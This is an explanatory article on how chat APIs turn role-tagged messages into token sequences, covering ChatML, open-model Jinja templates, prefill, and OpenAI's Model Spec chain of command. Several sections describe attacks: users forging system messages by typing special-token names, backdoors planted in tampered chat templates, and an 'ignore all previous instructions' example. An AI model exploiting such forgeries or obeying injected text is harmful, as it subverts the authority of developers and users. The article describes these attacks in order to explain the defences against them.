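# Message roles, chat templates and assistant prefill in language model APIs

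## How a list of messages becomes text that a model continues

A language model API is an online service that lets a program send input to a large language model and receive generated text. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models this way, and developers use it to build chatbots, coding agents and other applications. Developers send the input as a list of messages. Each message has content, usually text, and a role that labels its source: system for the instructions of whoever runs the application, user for the person using it, assistant for the model, and tool for the output of a program that the model has called. OpenAI also has a developer role, which it ranks below its own system messages. One party's contribution to the conversation is called a turn.

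A language model takes a single sequence of tokens as input and computes how that sequence is likely to continue. The provider's software therefore has to flatten the list of messages into one sequence, following a rule called the chat template. The template affects whether a user can forge a message from someone else and whether a developer can supply the opening words of the model's answer, known as prefill.

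### Predicting the next token

The symbols are tokens, which are numbered entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a short word, a piece of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a line break. In the vocabulary of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, the word "Hello" is number 9906 and a line break is number 198, according to a code sample in Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*. Given a sequence of these numbers, the model calculates how likely each entry in the vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks one entry, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. In the simplest case, the software runs the model 300 times to produce a reply of 300 tokens.

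Models learn to continue text in pre-training, by predicting what comes next in documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To predict the rest of that page well, a model needs a way to multiply.

A model that has only been pre-trained has no particular tendency to answer users. It can still serve as a rough assistant if its input reads like a transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant and stops where the assistant's next turn begins, because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied this kind of prompting as a baseline and found that the benefits of such modest interventions grew with model size.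 According to Marks and colleagues, the prompt contained fourteen earlier conversations in which the assistant behaved well.

Companies now also train the model on dialogues in a fixed format, adjusting it until the assistant replies as they want. Marks and colleagues think that this later training refines the assistant's character but leaves the underlying prediction process in place, though they are unsure how complete that account is. There is no dispute that, mechanically, a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", in the words of *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains a widely used software library for running open models.

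A model learns the convention in training, so it depends on the exact format it was trained on. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse, even if they come from another model built on the same pre-trained base. OpenAI similarly says that its openly downloadable gpt-oss models do not work correctly outside their training format.

### One request in ChatML

In March 2023, OpenAI gave developers API access to the model behind ChatGPT. Its earlier models had taken plain text, but this one took a list of messages. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* explained that the input still reached the model as tokens, in a new format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML).

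A small request shows the format at work. The question comes from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*; the system message is an addition for the sake of the example. In JSON, the text format for structured data that most web services use, the request looks like this:

```
{"messages": [
  {"role": "system", "content": "You are a zoology tutor."},
  {"role": "user", "content": "What is Latin for ant? (A) Apoidea, (B) Rhopalocera, (C) Formicidae"}
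]}
```

ChatML needs two special tokens to encode it, one that opens a message and one that closes it. Special tokens are, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines them, reserved entries in the vocabulary with a structural meaning and no linguistic one. Ordinary text should never produce them. The role goes in as a plain word directly after the opening token. Read from top to bottom, the right-hand column of this table is the whole of what the model receives:

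| Part of the request | What enters the sequence |
|---|---|
| Role of the first message | opening token, the word "system", line break |
| Its content | You are a zoology tutor. |
| End of the first message | closing token, line break |
| Role of the second message | opening token, the word "user", line break |
| Its content | What is Latin for ant? (A) Apoidea, (B) Rhopalocera, (C) Formicidae |
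| End of the second message | closing token, line break |
| Nothing in the JSON | opening token, the word "assistant", line break |

The bottom row is the generation prompt, which the software adds after the developer's messages to open the assistant's turn for the model to fill. Hugging Face notes that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Some models have no special tokens before the assistant's reply, so for them adding the prompt has no effect. The model ends its reply by generating the closing token, and the software then stops generation. When developers could still write ChatML by hand on Microsoft's service, Microsoft told them to register the closing token as a stop sequence so that generation would stop at the end of the message.

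Microsoft encodes the user message "Hello" and a generation prompt, in a compact form without line breaks between messages, as seven tokens: 100264, 882, 198, 9906, 100265, 100264, 78191. Token 100264 opens a message, so it occurs twice, and 100265 closes one. The words "user" and "assistant" are 882 and 78191, ordinary tokens that could appear in any sentence.

Only those two reserved numbers separate the messages, so it matters who can insert them. A user might type the characters that represent the opening token, add the word "system", and follow it with instructions. If the software converts those characters into number 100264, the user has forged a system message. OpenAI knew about this problem from the start. In its description of the format, which the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023) copied as *openai's chat markup language*, the company presented ChatML as a list in which special tokens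 are objects separate from text. It also showed the same conversation as one long string, labelled that version "unsafe", and compared the danger to SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Microsoft advised developers to prevent end users from entering the special tokens.

OpenAI hoped ChatML would do more than protect against forgery. In the text that edwardzjl preserved, the company wrote that because ChatML marks the source of each passage, a model can tell the developer's instructions from the user's and from its own output, and that this offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. However, the model must also learn to give each source its due weight, which is harder than marking the source and which no template can ensure.

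Other developers chose other encodings. PLaMo 2, a Japanese language model, uses one separator token where ChatML uses two, and its developers had already used that token in pre-training (*PLaMo 2 Technical Report*, 2025). The gpt-oss format puts a third special token between the role and the content, but a rendered request in OpenAI's documentation ends just as in ChatML, with an opening token and the word "assistant". Because formats vary so much, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of what happens when the same text appears under different roles, records the exact opening and closing markers for every model it tests. For openly downloadable models, the formatting rule usually comes as a small program in the templating language Jinja.

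### Prefill

If the developer of the zoology tutor wants only a letter as the answer, they can add a last message to the list, with the role assistant and the content "The answer is (". The software renders the first two messages as before, opens the assistant's turn, writes those words into it, and leaves out the closing token. The sequence then ends mid-sentence, just after the opening bracket, so the most likely next tokens are A, B and C.

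Anthropic runs the ant question this way, without a system message, on Claude Opus 4.5, part of the last generation of its models to accept a prefill. The request limits the reply to one token, which is "C". The API returns only the continuation, so the developer's code must join it to the prefill to get the full sentence.

The mathematics is short. Let x be the rendered request up to and including the generation prompt, and let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the tokens of the reply. Since the model generates one token at a time, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

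p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor has the form p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the probability of one token given the request and all of the reply so far. A prefill fixes the first k tokens. The model then generates only the remainder, with probability

p(yₖ₊₁, …, yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₖ) = p(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₖ) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prefill removes the first k factors and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose that without a prefill, the model would begin with "The answer is (" in one reply out of fifty. With the prefill, every reply begins that way, and the model continues as it would have in that one reply. The model's weights do not change, and the sequence does not record who wrote each token. A word has the same number in the same position whether the developer typed it or the model generated it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More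 Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation to study safety training, fixing the first k tokens of a reply and varying k.

The formula also shows how a prefill differs from an instruction. Putting "Answer with only the letter" in the system message changes x, which shifts all the factors, usually in the desired direction, but leaves other openings possible. In its advice on replacing prefill, Anthropic says that an instruction does not guarantee how a response starts, so the developer's code should check.

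Claude models that accept a prefill reject one that ends in a space, probably because tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, commonly store a space together with the word that follows it. In an example from Anthropic, the prefill is "Hello, my name is" and the continuation begins with a space and then "Claude". If the prefill had included that space, the model would have had to continue from a token sequence that was rare in its training data.

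Chat templates and prefill also work with models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. Masked diffusion models start from a reply full of blanks and fill them in over several passes. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests two families of them with ordinary chat templates. The test prompts include a prefill, a tag that opens a passage of reasoning, for arithmetic and number puzzles but not for programming tasks. The product formula above does not describe how such a model works, but the developer can still fix the first positions of the reply.

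Anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls how messages are rendered as text and can prefill whenever they like. In a hosted API, the provider decides whether to allow prefill. According to edwardzjl's copy of OpenAI's 2023 description, the company did not then allow models to complete partial messages, such as a half-written user message. Anthropic accepts a prefill on Claude 4.5 and earlier models that are still in service, and returns an error on all later models.

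### Synthetic assistant turns

Developers can also write complete assistant messages, called synthetic assistant turns, and place them earlier in the list. Anthropic told developers in November 2026 that earlier turns need not come from Claude and that they could use "synthetic assistant messages". Under its December wording, an assistant message is a prefill only if it comes last.

The software ends a synthetic assistant turn with a closing token, as it does any other message, but leaves a prefill open. After the synthetic turn come a user message and a new generation prompt, and the model starts a new reply from its first token. In the formula, a synthetic turn is part of x, while a prefill is y₁ to yₖ. The synthetic turn may influence the new reply, as everything in x may, but it doesn't fix any of the reply's words.

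Developers usually write assistant messages themselves to teach the model by example. Microsoft shows a tax assistant whose prompt contains two questions with sample answers, one about the filing deadline and one about refunds. The customer's actual question follows as the next user message, and the model tends to answer in the same manner. According to the document that edwardzjl copied, OpenAI at first recommended putting examples in system messages with the names "example_user" and "example_assistant", which kept them distinct from the real conversation. When the examples are plain assistant messages, nothing in the sequence distinguishes an invented answer from one the model gave earlier. Developers can insert invented answers because many APIs keep no record of the conversation by default and use whatever history arrives with the request.

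When a list ends in an assistant message, it is unclear whether the developer wants the model to continue that message or write a new one. Hugging Face has one setting that adds a generation prompt to start a new message, and another that removes the last message's closing token so the model can continue it. Using both produces an error. If the developer uses neither, the company's text-generation tool assumes a prefill, because most models do not support two assistant messages in a row.

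### "Human:" and "Assistant:"

In Anthropic's first API, developers sent one string instead of a list of messages. Two line breaks and "Human:" began the user's turn, and two line breaks and "Assistant:" began the model's. Anthropic's published rules required the first turn to be the human's and the last to be the assistant's. A prompt with only one line break before "Assistant:" produced an error, but the API removed a stray space after the final colon.

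In this format the developer did by hand what a chat template does, and every request had to end with the assistant's turn open. Prefill therefore needed no separate feature, because a developer could just add text after the last "Assistant:". Anthropic kept prefill when it moved to lists of messages, and its guide to the change covers it under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth".

System instructions were whatever text came before the first "Human:". Simon Willison found this design surprising in *Claude*, a short blog entry of 22 November 2023. Anthropic promised that Claude 2.1 would follow instructions in that position more closely than later ones, yet it recommended joining strings with special phrases between them. For Willison, this raised "red flags" about prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into text that a model is only meant to process. He did credit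 Anthropic with honesty, noting that OpenAI's separate JSON fields looked tidier but were also "concatenated together with special tokens into a single token stream".

Both designs give the model a single stream, but the string format made it easier for users to forge a role marker. Any user can type "Human:". A special token has its own number, which typed text can't produce as long as the software doesn't convert the token's spelling into that number. Anthropic's *Create a Text Completion* now marks the string interface as deprecated and directs developers to the Messages API, where they send roles and content as separate fields and Anthropic's software joins them.

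## Chat templates shipped with open-weight models: Hugging Face and Qwen

A hosted API renders the developer's messages where the developer can't see it happen. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model must render the messages, so the publisher includes the chat template in the download. Most of these templates are written in Jinja, a language web developers also use to fill pages with data. Many publishers distribute their models through Hugging Face's website, and Hugging Face's Transformers library runs the templates. The examples here come mainly from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, whose early templates fit on a few lines.

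A model's folder can hold the template in a separate file, `chat_template.jinja`, or as an entry in `tokenizer_config.json`, which stores the tokeniser's settings. If both exist, recent versions of Transformers use the separate file, but older programs vary in which one they use, according to peculiar-ragdoll's *Qwen Sharp Chat Templates*. Editing the copy that a program doesn't use has no effect. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template and the weights in one file.

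### Qwen2's template, line by line

Qwen2 uses the ChatML format, and Hugging Face shows the full Qwen2 template in the documentation of TRL, a library for training models further. In the table below, OPEN and CLOSE stand for the special tokens that begin and end a message, and `\n` is a line break. Jinja runs the code between `{%` and `%}` and outputs the value of the expression between `{{` and `}}`.

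| Template | Effect |
|---|---|
| `{% for message in messages %}` | Starts a loop that handles the messages in order |
| `{% if loop.first and messages[0]['role'] != 'system' %}` | On the first pass, checks whether the list lacks a system message at its head |
| `{{ OPEN + 'system\nYou are a helpful assistant.' + CLOSE + '\n' }}` | If so, writes a default system message |
| `{% endif %}` | Ends the check |
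| `{{ OPEN + message['role'] + '\n' + message['content'] + CLOSE + '\n' }}` | Writes the message itself: role, line break, content, closing token |
| `{% endfor %}` | Returns to the top for the next message |
| `{% if add_generation_prompt %}` | Checks whether the caller wants a new reply |
| `{{ OPEN + 'assistant\n' }}` | If so, opens the assistant's turn |
| `{% endif %}` | Ends the check |

If a developer sends only the user message "Hi!", the model receives two messages, because the template adds the default system message first. To avoid the default text, the developer must send their own system message, which can be empty. Qwen2.5's default also named Qwen and Alibaba Cloud. Default system messages often name the model and its creator because this helps the model answer questions like "Who are you?". Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) points out that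 Qwen 3 can still name its creator without a default system message.

Qwen2's template copies each message's role and content without checking them. If a developer misspells "assistant", the template puts the misspelled role in the prompt and raises no error.

### Opening a reply or continuing one

In Transformers, developers run the template by calling `apply_chat_template` on their list of messages. It returns the rendered text or, with `tokenize=True`, the token IDs. Two other settings control how the sequence ends.

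The first, `add_generation_prompt`, switches on the last three rows of the table. Developers turn it off when they prepare training data, because the assistant's replies are already in the list. The second, `continue_final_message`, is for prefill. Suppose the zoology tutor's list ends with an assistant message containing "The answer is (". The loop writes a closing token after it, as it does after every message. With `add_generation_prompt` on, a second assistant turn would then open, and the model would start a new answer instead of finishing the first. With `continue_final_message` on, Transformers removes the closing token, and the model fills in the letter. Developers cannot combine the two settings, because the last message must be closed for `add_generation_prompt` and open for `continue_final_message`.

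Many developers never call this function themselves. They pass the list to `TextGenerationPipeline`, which applies the template and runs the model in one step. If the last message is from the assistant, the pipeline treats it as a prefill and turns on `continue_final_message`. *Add assistant prefill for chat templates and TextGenerationPipeline* (Rocketknight1, 2024), a code change from September 2024, introduced this behaviour. Rocketknight1 also had to update several of the library's own tests because they ended in assistant messages. An application that reloads a stored conversation ending in the model's last answer can have the same problem, since the pipeline will try to extend that answer. Developers can override this default by setting `continue_final_message` themselves.

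### Switching off Qwen 3's reasoning

Qwen 3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, between an opening and a closing "think" tag. A caller who wants only the answer sets `enable_thinking` to false when rendering the messages. The template then adds the opening tag, an empty line, the closing tag and another empty line to the generation prompt. This looks as if the model has already finished reasoning, so it is likely to continue with the answer.

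This is a prefill that the template writes instead of the developer. In a tokenised chat that a contributor posted on Qwen's page for its 8-billion-parameter model, an empty reasoning section is four tokens long: 151667 for the opening tag, 271 for two line breaks, 151668 for the closing tag and 271 again. In the notation of the first section, the switch fixes y₁ to y₄, and the model generates the rest of the reply.

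QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from Qwen, always reasoned because its template ended every generation prompt with the opening reasoning tag. The template for Qwen3-Thinking-2507, a later model with only a reasoning mode, does the same. Because the opening tag is part of the input, the output contains only the closing tag, and Qwen's *Quickstart* describes this as normal. Programs that separate reasoning from answers must therefore handle output with or without the opening tag. The *qwen3 reasoning parser* in vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, accepts both.

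Qwen calls `enable_thinking` a hard switch. It also has a soft switch, which is an instruction, `/think` or `/no_think`, written in a user or system message. The model follows the most recent one, but this depends on what it learned in training. Users can change the soft switch but not the hard switch, which inserts the tokens before the model generates anything.

The same technique can end reasoning that has already begun. In Qwen's description of a thinking budget, the software generates up to a set number of tokens and checks whether the closing tag has appeared. If it hasn't, the software appends 24 tokens of text, written as if by the model, stating that the user's time is limited and it must answer now. The software then adds the closing tag and resumes generation. Qwen demonstrates this with a budget of 16 tokens but recommends more than 1,024 in practice.

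Later versions handle the switch differently. Qwen 3.5 models with 4 billion or more parameters reason by default, while those with 2 billion or fewer do not. According to scchow in *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8 (v22.3)*, an August 2026 page hosting a copy of Frédéric Guigand's replacement template, the official Qwen 3.8 template raises an error if a caller sets `enable_thinking` to false and controls the depth of reasoning through written instructions in the prompt, which specify very high effort by default.

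A developer's prefill can also switch reasoning off by accident. When the last message comes from the assistant and includes no reasoning, Qwen 3's template puts an empty reasoning section before its content. A prefill of "The answer is (" therefore lands after the closing tag, and the model cannot return to the reasoning section. Hugging Face lets developers start the reasoning instead by passing the name of the reasoning field to `continue_final_message`, which makes Transformers leave that section open. In the company's example, the question is "Explain 1+1" and the reasoning begins "The user wants a simple addition." llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, avoids the problem by rejecting requests that combine `enable_thinking` with an assistant prefill (*server : support jinja extra template kwargs*).

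### Old reasoning and the prompt cache

Qwen's *Key Concepts* advises developers to keep reasoning only in the final round of a conversation, except while the model is working through several tool calls. The Qwen 3 template enforces this rule. It searches backwards through the messages for the latest user message that is not a tool result, since Qwen formats tool results as user messages. It keeps the reasoning in assistant messages after that message and drops it from earlier ones. In the tokenised chat on Qwen's page, the assistant's first reply, "Hello user", therefore has no reasoning section, while its last, "I'm good", has an empty one.

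The template also looks for the closing tag inside each assistant message, because an application may store reasoning and answer together in one piece of text. *chat template.jinja*, a third-party copy of the Qwen 3 template, treats only the text after the last closing tag as the answer. If the assistant quoted the closing tag while explaining these tags to a user, the template drops everything before the quotation from the history the model receives with the next question.

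Dropping old reasoning saves tokens and keeps stale plans out of new tasks, but it makes prompt caching less effective. A prompt cache stores computation for the unchanged beginning of a request. When the user asks a new question, the template removes reasoning from the middle of the previous round, so the server has to recompute everything after the first change. For this reason, Guigand's replacement template keeps all past reasoning by default. Developers who are short of memory can turn removal back on and accept the extra computation.

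Hugging Face calls a template prefix-preserving if it renders earlier messages identically whatever comes after them. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* shows that Qwen 3's template is not. In the example, a user asks for 2 × 3, and the assistant calls a multiplication tool without any reasoning. While the call is the last message, the template places an empty reasoning section before it. When the tool's result, 6, is added, the template omits that section from the earlier message. Hugging Face's training software finds the tokens around a tool result by comparing the sequence with and without it, which works only if the earlier part stays the same. The company therefore substitutes a modified template that always includes the section.

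### How families differ

Models fine-tuned from the same base model can need different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. The Mistral-7B-Instruct template puts markers around each user message and none before the assistant's reply, while the Zephyr template puts a role marker before every message.

Google's first two generations of Gemma models have no system role. Their template stops with an error if the message list begins with a system message, so developers have to put their instructions in the first user message. Gemma 3 accepts a system message, but its template copies the text to the beginning of the first user turn, so the token sequence still has no system role.

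Early Gemma and Mistral templates also require user and assistant messages to alternate, so two user messages in a row cause an error. Qwen2's loop renders them without an error. Newer Qwen-type templates are stricter about order. One posted by the Hugging Face user khtsly raises an error if a system message appears anywhere but at the beginning, or if the message list contains no user query.

Other templates add their own text. The template for Meta's Llama 3.1 always writes a system message containing the model's knowledge cutoff month and the current date. If the calling software supplies no date, the template uses 26 July 2024. A default prompt can also change after release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI (2025) lists a new default system prompt for Kimi K2 in its changelog for 18 July 2025. Two people with identical weights could therefore get different behaviour if only one had the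 update.

Templates can differ even between sizes of one model. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) studies models trained as sellers, using four sizes from one family with reasoning switched off. The templates of the two larger models add an empty reasoning section, which makes their generation prompts 14 tokens long, compared with 10 for the two smaller models. The researchers kept each model's own template because the longer version would have started the smaller models' replies with a pattern absent from their instruction training. The effects of that are harder to predict than the effects of the mismatch between templates.

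### What a mismatch costs

A common mistake is to begin the sequence with two start tokens. Many templates write a start token, and many tokenisers add one by default, so a developer who renders the messages as text and then tokenises them separately can end up with both. Hugging Face warns that the duplicate hurts performance but gives no figure. Developers can avoid it by letting `apply_chat_template` do the tokenising, or by setting `add_special_tokens=False` in the second step. Qwen has no start token, so it does not have this problem.

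vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's benchmark of about 4,000 requests, in which the downloaded Kimi K2 model produced only 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own API. The generation prompt was missing on vLLM. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template function only the settings that the function explicitly declares, and Kimi's did not declare `add_generation_prompt`. The sequence therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model continued with plain text instead of beginning a reply. When the engineer rendered the prompts separately and sent vLLM the finished text, most of the failures went away.

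A second fault affected conversations in which an earlier assistant message had empty content. vLLM turned the empty text into a list before running the template, which expected text and so printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid tool calls rose to 971 by one count in the post and 1,007 by another. Many of the remaining errors occurred because the model called tools that the request did not offer, which Moonshot's API prevents by restricting generation. The weights did not change between runs, so anyone judging Kimi K2 by the first run would have blamed the model for a rendering error.

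Different programs also use different Jinja interpreters. Qwen declined a contributor's addition to the Qwen 3 template partly because it used a tag that only Hugging Face's software supports, which could have caused problems for people running GGUF files.

Leaving out the template altogether doesn't always hurt performance. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared prompts with and without the template on 200 mathematics questions per model, each with one worked example in the prompt. All six models scored lower with the template, usually by a substantial amount. This may be because a worked example followed by a new problem resembles the documents that models continue in pre-training. The result doesn't contradict Hugging Face's warning about drastically worse performance, which concerns chats with the wrong markers.

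The template also affects the style of the output. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) collected 50 answers from each model to the request "Write a metaphor about time." With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the answers varied much more and also compared time to a mirror, a currency or a shadow. According to *As a Language Model* (2026), the template makes models disclaim inner experience more and describe it less. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations produced the same disclaimers without a template in all three models tested. The results of studies on how models talk about themselves therefore depend partly on the template.

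### User text that spells a special token

As the first section explained, a user who can insert special tokens can forge a message from someone else. The usual way of running a Jinja template makes this possible. The template produces one long string with special tokens written out by name, and the tokeniser replaces each name with its reserved number. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 ordinary entries, and the tokens that open and close a message come after them, as 151644 and 151645. If a user types the name of the opening token, the tokeniser replaces it with 151644, just as it does with the template's own marker.

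Hugging Face's tokenisers have a setting, `split_special_tokens`, that breaks such names into ordinary pieces of text. It is normally off, as in the configuration that khtsly published. Turning it on for the whole rendered string would also break up the template's own markers, leaving the model's input without any message structure. To use the setting safely, the software has to encode each message's content separately with it on, then insert the reserved numbers for the markers itself. The software can instead remove the names from user text before rendering. tiktoken, OpenAI's open-source tokeniser, raises an error by default when it finds the name of a special token in ordinary text.

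Moonshot has handled this in two ways. In July 2025, it changed Kimi K2's tokeniser to convert the written names of special tokens to their numbers. This suits the render-then-tokenise method but leaves whoever runs the model to filter user text. For Kimi K3, released a year later, Moonshot replaced the Jinja template with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM's implementation preserves the exact boundaries of control tokens and treats text from users and tools as ordinary content. If a user types a marker's name, the model receives it as ordinary text.

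The Chinese developer DeepSeek also released its V4 Pro model and a later version, V4-Pro-0813, without a Jinja template. It supplies Python scripts with test cases instead. Those scripts produce a string, so the program that tokenises it still has to guard against forged markers. Much of the software for running open models expects a Jinja template. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF*, a repackaged version of a sister model, includes one that Unsloth tested on more than 4,000 conversations.

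### Tampered templates

A template runs on every request and controls everything the model receives, yet many people download it from a third party. Model companies usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers produce the compressed GGUF copies that people run at home. Someone who republishes a model could alter its template to add hidden instructions to prompts without changing the weights. For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) uploaded tampered models to Hugging Face to test whether anyone would notice. The site's security scans raised no warning, because they look for malware and unsafe file formats, and a template is plain text. The researchers removed the files and informed Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither company had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

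Programs that run templates can confine them to a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to the rest of the computer. This protects against attacks like those made possible by a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, which allowed a malicious template to run arbitrary code on the user's machine. A sandbox does not stop a template from adding text to the prompt, because templates also do this for legitimate reasons. Qwen2's template, for example, adds a default system message.

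Developers can catch added text by comparing the downloaded template with the original publisher's copy, line by line, before they load the model. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but it needs a trustworthy original and also flags legitimate changes, such as a company's own system prompt or Guigand's repairs to the Qwen templates. Hosting sites could instead scan for suspicious combinations of instructions, although a careful attacker could disguise them. Manual review may be more practical than the number of files suggests. Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them.

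## OpenAI's system and developer messages and their order of authority

A chat template records where each message came from. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets the order of precedence when messages conflict. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then those of the user. Developers used to put their instructions in system messages. Those instructions now have a separate developer role, and OpenAI reserves the system role for itself.

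The Spec is partly a target. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it usually describes model behaviour from the present to three months ahead. Experiments are needed to show how closely models follow the order of authority, and a later section covers them.

### How "system" became "developer"

In the ChatML request in the first section, the tutor's developer wrote "You are a zoology tutor." in a system message. OpenAI also has standing instructions of its own, and with only one system role, the sequence did not show whether an instruction came from OpenAI or from one of its customers.

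The first Model Spec, in May 2024, separated the two by ranking platform (OpenAI), developer and user in that order. OpenAI brought the new name to the API in December 2024 with the full version of o1, its first reasoning model. In its documentation, OpenAI told developers to replace system messages with developer messages from o1 on, citing the Spec's chain of command, though old code kept working. Microsoft, which hosts the same models, treats system messages sent to them as developer messages and advises against using both kinds in one request.

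OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* kept the same three parties in February 2025 but changed the structure around them. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the new edition brought the rules that had stood outside the chain of command into it, with two further levels, guideline and untrusted text, below the user. He concluded that whoever held the platform level could now change the other rules.

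Until September 2025, the platform level and OpenAI's system messages had the same authority. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI then renamed the top level "root" and placed it above system to make clear which parts of the Model Spec no conversation can override. OpenAI's system messages now rank second.

Updates in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt mainly with other matters, such as conversations with teenagers. The edition of 29 October 2026 reorganised the whole document around five values and, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, began to call the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". It did not change the division of labour. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's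 work subject to both.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous version and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The main exception was the principle that a model should limit and disclose the side effects of its actions. OpenAI moved this principle from root to user level, so a user can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regretted the move but noted that it may make little practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

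### The fields of a message

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) defines five fields for a message, and most messages need only some of them.

| Field | Content | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| `role` | The source of the message: system, developer, user, assistant or tool | The application |
| `recipient` | Where the application should send the message, such as the name of a function | The model, or the application when it dictates the choice of tool |
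| `content` | Text, untrusted text, images or audio | The model, in messages it generates |
| `settings` | Options such as a limit on the number of tokens, in system and developer messages only | The application |
| `end_turn` | True or false, in assistant messages only: whether the model hands back control | The model |

In an example message from OpenAI, the role is assistant, the recipient is `python`, the content is the line of code `import this`, and `end_turn` is false. The application runs the code, adds the output to the conversation as a tool message, and runs the model again. It repeats this process until the model produces a message with `end_turn` set to true.

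The application sets each message's role, which matters because the role determines the message's authority. If the model could choose the role of its next message, it could write a developer instruction and then follow it.

These definitions are for reasoning about behaviour, and a developer can't copy all five fields into a request. OpenAI warns that some describe options still under development and refers developers to the API reference for what the public service accepts. OpenAI also says it tries to keep internal token formats out of the Spec because they may change even when the desired behaviour does not.

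### Six levels of authority

The Spec's sections have a level of authority, as messages do, because many of them are only defaults that a developer or user may replace.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and the detailed policies it contains | Nobody |
| System | The Spec, OpenAI's policies and OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI, through system messages |
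| Developer | Developer messages and some of the Spec's defaults | OpenAI; developers can replace the defaults |
| User | User messages and some of the Spec's defaults | OpenAI and developers; users can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | The weakest of the Spec's defaults | Developers and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages; quoted or untrusted text, images and attached files in any message | Not applicable, since these bind nobody |

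No message can set a root rule. Even if OpenAI uses a system message to announce a "safety testing mode" that suspends all policies, the model should still refuse what the root rules prohibit. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. The system level exists for rules that need to vary, for example by product or user age.

Below that level, OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. This argument is stronger for a shop's chatbot, which customers can stop using, than for software that an employer or school requires people to use.

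User-level defaults and guidelines, the two lowest levels with any authority, differ in how explicit an override has to be. The Spec's advice against swearing is only a guideline, so a user can override it implicitly, for example by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, and OpenAI wants users to ask openly for any departure from them so that the change is visible.

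A model following the Spec first collects every instruction that might apply, from the Spec itself and from unquoted text in system, developer and user messages. Each instruction has the same level of authority as its source. The model then drops an instruction if it conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it looks like a mistake. The model should try to follow the rest.

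Recency therefore matters only between messages at the same level. A new developer message can cancel an earlier one, but a later user message cannot cancel either. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor that must give hints rather than solutions, and a ninth-grade student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should offer to work through the problem with the student and ask for an equation. The model should also not let lower-level text influence how it interprets higher-level rules, even if that text contains commands, moral appeals or claims that the rules, properly understood, require compliance.

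The October 2026 edition adds a rule for applications that remember earlier conversations. A preference that the model infers from context may never outweigh an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). For example, if a developer asks for formal English, the model must use it even if it has inferred that the user likes slang.

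OpenAI may insert a system message into a developer's request, and the developer may not know about it. Users usually see neither system nor developer messages. The model cannot tell whether an API request has an end user behind it. Under the Spec, developer and user messages are interchangeable unless both are present, in which case developer messages rank higher.

### Why assistant and tool messages carry no authority

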